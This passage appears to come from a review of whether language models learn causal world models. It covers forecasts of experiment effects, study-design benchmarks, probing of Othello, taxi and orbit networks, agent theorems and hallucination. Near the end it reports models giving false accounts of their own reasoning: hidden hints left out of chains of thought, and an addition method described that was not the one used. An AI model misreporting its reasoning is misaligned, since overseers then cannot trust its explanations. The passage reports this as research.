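Renaming the variables in small causal graphs easily ruled out memorised facts. Renaming genes also removes most of the information a language model can use, because the model relies on a gene's name to connect it to the literature. The closest published tests cover tasks other than predicting the effects of knockouts. In *GenoMorph* (2026), which covers reasoning about genetic diseases, replacing the names of genes and molecules with codes cut the accuracy of a text-only Qwen3 model from about 89% to 49%. Accuracy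 fell less for models that also received DNA sequences.

Hiding gene names may not prevent recall. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tasks in which agents analyse data from single cells with coded gene names. In one task, the models recognised the original study from its background description and recalled its main finding.

A description of what a gene does could also reveal its identity. A fair test for knockouts would hide the names and descriptions but keep measured effects of related knockouts, like those in SUMMER's prompts. A model that still did well would be reasoning from those measurements. It would also need to beat their plain average, which doesn't require names once the related genes are chosen.

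## Experiments with unpublished results

Besides hiding names, researchers can stop a model from recalling a result by asking about experiments whose results nobody had published when the model's training ended. Social science has many of these, because researchers often register a plan publicly long before they report what happened. In a typical experiment, randomly chosen participants read a message or receive a payment, and the others don't. Because the choice is random, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the effect of the intervention, such as do(message = shown).

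### Simulated survey participants

The best-known study of this kind, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. GPT-4 answered the surveys as if it were the participants, rather than predicting the effects directly.

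For example, a city might want to know whether people support a new bus lane more strongly after reading that it would save passengers ten minutes.

1. The prompt describes a person, such as a 52-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Democratic.
2. It adds what she would have read in one condition of the experiment, which is either the message or nothing.
3. GPT-4 answers the survey question as that person, rating her support for the lane from 0 to 100.
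4. After many such answers, the researchers take the average for each condition. If it is 54 without the message and 62 with it, the predicted effect is 8 points.
5. They compare this with the real experiment. If real people averaged 50 and 54, the true effect was 4 points.

Across all the experiments, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 1 means that plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. Human forecasters did no better.

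*Nature* published a revised version in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was still high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cut-off, so memorised results can't explain the success. A second collection covered 15 "megastudies", which each test many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones worked better than either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

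Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and 119 experts to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, which suggests the ability was fairly new at the time.

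### Ranking effects and sizing them

GPT-4 was much better at predicting which effects would be large than at predicting how large they would be. According to Bickley, it estimated effects at about twice their real size. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, as four invented messages about the bus lane show:

| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
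| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The predictions rank the messages perfectly, and the correlation is exactly 1. But as estimates of the effects' size, they are no better than predicting that no message would have any effect. Each prediction is twice the actual effect, so both approaches give errors of 1, 2, 4 and 5 points.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A city that wants to send only its best message will correctly choose D, but a city that pays for any message worth at least 3 points will waste money on B. A researcher planning an experiment on D will recruit far too few people, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. An experiment designed to detect 10 points has a quarter of the participants it needs to detect 5.

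Halving every prediction would correct the table, but a forecaster can learn that the factor is two only from real experiments, and it may be different for another topic. A forecaster can also get a high correlation over many experiments while knowing little about each one. For example, if messages about bus lanes usually change opinions and messages about abortion almost never do, a forecaster who knew only this would get a high correlation without knowing which bus lane message works best.

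*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) found the same pattern when GPT-4 took the place of the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were too large. Because the original results were already in print, memory may have helped GPT-4 get the directions of the effects right, though it evidently didn't help much with their sizes.

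### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Researchers often check simulated participants by comparing their answers with real people's, but a simulation can match those answers closely and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. In the bus example, a simulation that averaged 70 without the message and 74 with it would be 20 points too high in both groups but would predict the effect exactly. One that averaged 52 in both groups would be only 2 points off in each but would predict no effect.

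In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 treatments. The models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental actions. On a scale of 0 to 100, these predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as those of two simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

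Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When the prompt included answers from similar people, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones for all three models, but the error in the predicted effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions about actions, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A researcher who had tested prompts only on people outside the treatment groups would have chosen this prompt.

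Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. Li and Ji's convincing explanation is that GPT-4o-mini seems to have overestimated how closely people's actions follow their climate beliefs. The correlation between the two was only 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in the model's simulated data, and one prompt raised it to 0.75. Li and Ji also rewrote some treatments to argue for the opposite. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally shifted in the expected direction, but the predicted effects on actions followed no consistent pattern.

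Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, should therefore be harder to predict than surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report an accuracy of 78% on 276 field experiments from economics, with worse results on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, had less encouraging results when they simulated the participants in two vaccination trials with GPT-4o and four open models from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. In one trial, the treatments for residents of Sweden included an offer of 200 kronor for a first COVID-19 vaccination. In the other, villages in rural Ghana received a health message or one of two cash incentives.

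In the Swedish data that the researchers held back for testing, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. After training on earlier vaccination experiments and surveys, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Without that training, they got some vaccination rates wrong by as much as 75 points.

The team then trained the open models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the participants from the same trial. This brought the simulated vaccination rates close to the real ones. In Sweden it also made the models fairly good at identifying who would get vaccinated, although a regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well. But the models' estimates of the payment's effect were only 1.6 to 2.8 points, because the effect in the pilot happened to be 1.6. Knowing who gets vaccinated, which can be learned from observation alone, doesn't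 reveal who would get vaccinated *because of* a payment.

The Ghanaian trial provides little evidence about the trained models. Whole villages received the same treatment, and vaccination rates varied so much between villages that sampling noise alone could produce errors of up to 14 points. Predicting no effect gave an error of 10 points, so the trial could hardly distinguish a model that had learned the effects from one that had learned nothing.

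Older models can sometimes predict the effects of unfamiliar treatments. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had several copies of GPT-4o discuss foreign-policy decisions, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. One treatment described the options in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. With so few comparisons, predicting each direction by coin toss would produce at least five matches about one time in nine. GPT-4o may also have seen the human results, which were published in 2022, and the treatments use well-known psychological biases.

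### Forecasts from a study's plan

The strongest evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026), which used a different method. Vivalt gave each model the registered plan of an economics study and asked for the effect itself. For example, one question was how a set of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The models had no internet access or other tools. Vivalt searched for when each study's results first became public, and tested each model only on studies whose results came out after its training cut-off. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

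Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about 5 points on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 100. The table shows the mean squared error for the same 862 questions, with each paper weighted equally.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
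| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments, because the effect measured in an experiment with few participants can differ from the true effect. Where Vivalt could estimate this noise and subtract it, Astra's error fell to 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting no effect.

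These forecasts were also roughly the right size. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 higher for one treatment than for another, the reported effect was on average 0.086 higher. The average was also 0.086 for Opus 4.8, and it was 0.090 for Fable 5. Forecasts that were always double the reported effect, like those in the bus table, would give 0.050. The improvement over GPT-4 may come from better models or from the method, since a model that forecasts an effect directly can take into account that most treatments do little. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods using the same models and experiments.

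The study has some weaknesses. The models' advantage is smaller when every question counts equally (0.016 for Astra, against 0.025 for the average of other papers), and a few papers account for much of the error. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. Of the 14,103 questions that could be drawn from the plans, only 1,459 had a usable, closely matching result in a paper. There were no human forecasts for these experiments, so it isn't clear whether economists would have done better.

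Even so, this is good evidence that current models can predict the effects of real interventions before the results are published. The failures with vaccination and climate involved older or smaller models, so they don't show the limit of what Astra can do. But an average over 21 papers doesn't guarantee a good forecast for any one of them, and someone planning a cash incentive in a Ghanaian village still has little evidence that a forecast for that program would be accurate.

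### How new these experiments are

The results in Vivalt's study were new to the models, but much of the text that language models learn from is about people and their choices, including reports of thousands of earlier experiments. A model trained on studies of many cash incentives doesn't need a new theory of human behaviour to predict that another one will raise vaccination a little.

Vivalt's baselines show that the models' predictions draw on more than the size of a typical effect, but not how much more, because the average effect in other papers mixes pricing in shops with quite different treatments. A tougher baseline would average past results for the treatments most similar to the new one, as Fawkes and colleagues did with related genes. Vivalt calculated something like this for an older collection of development programmes, using past studies of the same programme and outcome to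 predict the next result, with a median error of 0.093. Astra's 0.053 is much lower, but the experiments are different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model may not reproduce a result even when the result is in its training data. Batistoni and colleagues found the Swedish vaccination trial in the published training data of OLMo 2, yet that model didn't reproduce the trial's results. GPT-4o predicted that the payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 points, which is the figure in the published paper, while the effect in the held-out data was 4.7. GPT-4o may have recalled the published figure or matched it by luck, and nobody outside OpenAI can search its training data to find out.

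Text about people is also uneven. Batistoni and colleagues found that three of the four open models, before any extra training, predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education and altruism, though the real data showed almost no such pattern. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. That study covers survey answers, not treatment effects, but such stereotypes could easily distort predictions of who will respond to a treatment.

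### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 did so 65% of the time. The ranges also tended to be wider where the forecasts were less accurate. This helps in deciding which experiments to run, because the money is best spent where the forecast is least certain.

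Earlier evidence came from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested models with BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a paper's abstract, the real one and one with an altered result, and the model must choose the real one. In an invented example, the real abstract reports that silencing a brain region slowed learning in mice, and the altered one reports that it sped learning up. The models chose correctly more often than human experts did, and they were more accurate when they were more confident.

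However, the task is easier than forecasting. The model chooses between two given results, so guessing is right half the time, and it doesn't have to predict the size of an effect or consider a third outcome. The rest of the abstract may also contain clues, since the authors already knew the result when they wrote it. For example, they may have chosen background facts that make the finding seem natural. Some neuroscience papers also report only correlations, so a correct choice isn't always a correct prediction about an intervention. The confidence result applies to choices between two written options, and a model that has to produce the outcome itself could be much less reliable.

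### Designing the study

Governments seldom introduce a tax cut at random, so simply comparing places with and without one can give an estimate of its effect that is as misleading as the readings from the lamp and the pump. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a study that avoids this problem. The benchmark contains 744 published studies of real policies. For each one, the model reads about the policy, its setting and the aim of the study, but gets no causal graph. It must then propose a method, the groups to compare, the variables to measure and the assumptions the method needs.

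The most common method in the collection is difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places with the policy and in places without it. If output grew by 6% in regions with a tax cut and by 4% in similar regions without one, the estimated effect of the cut is 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the cut.

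A grader compared each proposal with the original study and gave a score from 0 to 1. To limit recall, the main test used only the 74 papers published in 2025. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Overall score | Correct method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.54 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.42 | 36% |

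The scores in the second column are worse than they look, because without help no model did as well as a program that always proposed difference-in-differences. That program would be right 57% of the time, since 42 of the 74 studies used that method.

GPT-5.1 scored highest, at about 0.65 each, on naming the outcome, the policy variable and the other factors to control for, and between 0.49 and 0.54 on the method, the groups to compare, the reasoning and the explanation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models can identify the relevant parts of a policy but often fail to combine them into a workable design. When they divided the job among seven specialised agents, one of which tested the proposed analysis on made-up data, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Its choice of method improved only to 52%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose to 65%.

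InterveneBench doesn't test whether models can predict the size of an effect, so a low score is compatible with good forecasts like those in Vivalt's study. The researchers report neither the models' confidence nor how well human experts would do, and newer models have replaced all of those in the table. Also, the only answers counted as correct are what the original researchers did. Economists can often study the same policy in more than one sound way, so some designs that lost points may have been good.

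## What happens inside the network

A correct forecast of a vaccination rate doesn't show how the language model produced it. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the forecast came from an internal causal model, meaning one that the network's computation encodes and its predictions depend on.

Each layer of a network turns a list of numbers, called activations, into a new list, and the final list gives the probabilities for the next token. To find out whether the activations encode some variable, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts the variable from the activations. If the probe's predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the variable.

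Being able to read a variable from a network's activations with a probe is fairly weak evidence that the network represents and uses that variable. A complicated probe may compute the variable itself from cruder information. The network may also encode the variable without ever using it. For example, a lamp on a machine may show with 90% accuracy whether the pump is running, even though switching the lamp by hand does nothing to the pressure. Similarly, changing a variable that researchers can read from the activations may not affect the network's output.

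A better test is to change the activations so that they encode a different value, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the prediction changes to match. This is an intervention on the network itself, and like an intervention on the machine, it distinguishes causation from correlation.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network's training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", without a board or any rules. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves.

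After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The team also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without the games that began with it, a quarter of the total. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the best probe's accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

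If it is Black's turn and three neighbouring squares in a row are black, white and empty, Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be legal only if it trapped a disc in another direction. In the editing test, Li and colleagues made changes like this in the network's activations without changing the list of moves. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

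With the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The team repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network applied the rules correctly to positions unlike any in its training. A network that had only learned to repeat move sequences, as the causal parrots argument would suggest, should have failed this test.

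The original probes had to be fairly complicated, because a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, was wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. This may be an efficient way to store the board, since the same rules then apply to both players.

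It also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case. When they erased a disc instead, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

The network seems to use both its internal board and some kind of shortcut. In the second half of a game, it often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable, but edits to the board still changed its predictions in these endgames.

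Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. These models also had to train on Othello first. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on their measure.

### A street map that failed under detours

Legal moves are not always good evidence of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for stricter tests, using the example of a game where players drop discs into any column that isn't full. If the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking which are full, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

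Three networks were trained from scratch on routes through Manhattan, built from a dataset of real taxi rides. Each sequence named a start and a destination, followed by directions such as "N" or "SW". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were slightly altered, and the third on random walks.

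One of the stricter tests uses two different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same turns are possible from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. In another test, the researchers add detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a different legal one at random moments, which amounts to an intervention such as do(turn = east). The network then has to produce a route to the destination from wherever the taxi ends up.

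| Training routes | Position read correctly by a probe | Same continuations after both routes | Valid rides, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes did well on standard measures. Nearly all of its next turns were legal, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could usually read the taxi's position. But with detours at 1% of turns, almost a third of its routes became invalid.

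Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets. The team then added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes couldn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

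In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations inside the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found activations for nearly all of the intersections and tested them by "teleporting" the taxi. For example, if the taxi was one block from its destination and had to turn north, they subtracted the activations for its current intersection and added those for an intersection from which it would have to turn east. In 200 such tests, the network chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used the activations for random intersections.

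The network also encodes many of the effects of its actions. When Beckmann and colleagues activated its representation of an intersection and fed in a turn, the intersection whose activation grew most was the correct next one for 77% of streets. A separate "compass" encodes the direction of the destination. Setting it to north made the taxi head roughly north. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

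So the network does have a map and uses it, but it fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small set of overlapping patterns, so activating one intersection also partly activates others. When the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the signal for the true position weakens. Another intersection can then dominate, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but may not be at the true position. Often this doesn't lead to an illegal turn straight away, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

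Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the success rate in a severe version of the detour test from 63% to 72%. That supports the explanation, though more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read fewer than a fifth of the intersections in either of the other two networks, and both almost never passed the detour test. The main difference is probably the training data. Random walks include all kinds of turns from every part of the city, like a large set of randomised experiments, while shortest routes leave out every turn that a sensible driver would avoid. The pattern is the same in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues report that a network trained on random games played almost perfectly when they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Records of skilled behaviour, which make up much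 of the text that language models train on, may therefore be a poor source of knowledge about unusual interventions.

### Planets and the law of gravity

The third case concerns a law of nature. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law gave the force behind the motion:

F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

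In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not been trained on. The team then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's law would need only a few examples.

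The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and each sample gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on the distance between planet and star. The same procedure found the correct law every time when the researchers gave a program the true positions, speeds and masses. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

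Two papers from February 2026 dispute what this shows. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the extra training damaged the network it was supposed to measure. Every star in the extra training data had the same mass, so the network could do well there without a general law, and it lost some of its information about speed and distance. In unfamiliar systems, the output of a linear probe on the original network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the network after extra training.

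Extra training can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, which all the networks had predicted badly, probes found almost no trace of the energy. After extra training on the energy, a network's answers correlated at 0.71 with the right ones. It had presumably learned about the energy from the test itself.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original network received its data. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, each treated as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. It never fully learned this, which made distances hard to calculate. They trained new networks on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could see. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity, where 1 is perfect.

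| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network is given only a planet's last two positions, it seems to calculate forces as Newton did. When it is given a hundred, it seems to fit an ellipse as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions are more accurate. If an intervention such as a collision knocks the planet onto a new path, the force-based network should adjust almost immediately, while the ellipse-fitting network will keep using positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this.

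These results also weaken the case from Internò and colleagues. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most about 83% of the variation in the force, less than the 90% or so that a probe could read from the ellipse-fitting network. So researchers may be able to read the force quite well from a network that predicts orbits in some other way. Neither team edited the force inside a network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, as the Othello and taxi researchers did with the board and the position. Researchers can also change the planetary system instead of the network. The test sets in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) contain pairs of planetary systems that differ in only one parameter.

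Vafa and colleagues applied the extra-training method to Othello by training an Othello network further on random yes-or-no labels for boards. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer to any question about the board, but the network was no more consistent about this than one never trained on the game. Unless the extra training simply destroyed the network's representation of the board, a network can use such a representation to choose legal moves without reusing it to answer a new question.

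### Tracing a full language model

Each of these small networks was trained for the purpose, on millions of examples from a single system. They show that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model that the predictions depend on, but not how often this happens in a general language model, which has to work from a few pages of text about a new system.

Researchers can run the stricter tests on a language model without looking inside it. In a puzzle by Vafa and colleagues, three people sit in three seats, and a model reads statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further statements after either set, and GPT-4 did so only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is now very old, and nobody seems to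 have repeated the test on current models.

Researchers at Anthropic developed a way to trace a model's intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The method breaks the model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and graphs how these affect one another for a particular prompt. According to the study, the graphs only generate hypotheses, which the researchers test by changing the features.

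When someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Texas" become active before the model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced these features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depends on the intermediate "Texas" step, not only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

This is the same kind of evidence as in Othello, and it comes from a real language model. But the facts about Texas and California appeared many times in its training data, and being the capital of a state isn't a causal relationship. The experiment shows that the model can combine two facts internally, but not that it can internally build the equations of an unfamiliar machine and use them to work out the effects of an intervention.

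Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably show what happened inside the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the network used, and the description probably came from the many explanations of addition in the model's training data.

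Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. So if a model predicts that lighting the lamp will raise the pressure and explains that the lamp warms the gas, the explanation is poor evidence of what produced the prediction. The same caution applies to world models that an agent writes down, like the notes in the unfamiliar games.

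### What the theorems require

Researchers can look for a world model or try to prove that a capable agent must have one. Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose an agent bets on whether the pressure in the machine will be high. Before each bet, someone forces the pressure to be low with probability q, and otherwise switches the pump on. The agent knows q but not which of these happened. With the pump on, pressure is high 80% of the time, so the chance of high pressure is (1 − q) × 0.8. The agent should bet on high pressure when this is above 0.5, which is when q is below 0.375.

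An observer who knows nothing about the machine, but sees the agent change its bet at 0.375, can work backwards:

0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

The observer can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities by repeating this with other combinations of interventions. The agent's decisions must therefore contain all of that information. If the decisions are only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

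The agent must make good decisions under every mixture of such interventions on the relevant variables, and must know which mixture applies. The theorem also covers only agents whose decisions don't affect the system, such as someone who bets on the pressure rather than someone who operates the pump.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed that last restriction. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can see. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the rules must stay the same. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the agent's choices then reveal an estimate of P whose error is at most

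√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models. For example, if an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of 10 steps, its model's error for an action that works 80% of the time is at most 0.20. The limit falls to 0.06 for goals of 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps.

The proof again relies on an agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button starts the pump 80% of the time, and the agent must commit to one of two outcomes for ten presses, either at least k successes or fewer than k. It should choose "at least k" up to k = 8, where the chance of at least k successes is 68%, and switch to "fewer than k" at k = 9, where that chance falls to 38%. Switching there shows that it expects about eight successes.

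Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. To start the pump with one press, an agent only has to know which button works most often, not how often it works. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything useful about the probabilities from even perfect performance on one-step goals. A language model that reliably names the best next action may therefore lack a model of the system.

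The word "contain" in the title also has a weaker meaning than it might seem to. The theorem shows that someone could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the network encodes them in any particular place or uses them to choose actions, so it can't replace an editing experiment. The agent may also base its actions on everything that has happened so far, so a model in its notes would satisfy the theorem just as well as one in the network.

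The larger problem for unfamiliar systems is that both theorems assume an agent that is already competent in the environment and derive what it must know. They don't show that an agent new to the environment will be competent. An agent that has to press each button a few times to learn what it does will already have failed some of the goals on the list. If it does well later, the theorem implies that it has a model by then, but not that it had one at the start.

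Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that an agent can adapt to interventions only if its data and prior assumptions are enough to identify the causal relationships. An agent that has only watched the machine, and so has just the logbook of lamp and pressure readings, doesn't have enough. Suppose someone forces the pressure low in a fifth of the rounds and lights the lamp by hand in the rest. If the lamp raises the pressure, the chance of high pressure is 0.8 × 0.74 = 59%, and the agent should bet on high. If a hidden pump drives both the lamp and the pressure, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it should bet on low. Both machines produce the same logbook, so no agent can get both bets right from the log alone, however good its network is. A few dozen flips of the lamp switch would usually be enough to tell the machines apart.

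## Confident answers without the knowledge to support them

A model with only the logbook of lamp and pressure readings should decline to predict what the lamp switch will do, but language models often answer anyway. They may also answer when a question contains a false premise ("Why does lighting the lamp raise the pressure?") or asks about something that doesn't exist, such as the machine's second pump.

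Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace confident but unsupported answers to two stages in a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model only learns to continue text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that it can learn, but no pattern reveals a birthday that the training text never mentions. Because the training text contains many sentences that state birthdays, the model completes a sentence about an unknown birthday with a plausible date.

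The paper proves that a pretrained network's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many are missing altogether, just as a survey that finds many bird species only once has probably missed many others. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true. A more general theorem relates errors in writing statements to errors in judging them. A network that misjudges 10% of an even mixture of true and false statements will produce false statements at least about 20% of the time. Both results assume that the network is well calibrated, as pretrained networks usually are.

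If a prompt describes a machine completely, a model can work out what closing a valve will do. But if nobody has described the machine, the effect may be as arbitrary to the model as a person's birthday, which it can't work out from other facts.

In the second stage, developers train the network further and could teach it to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten well-known tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error costs t / (1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, an answer scores on average

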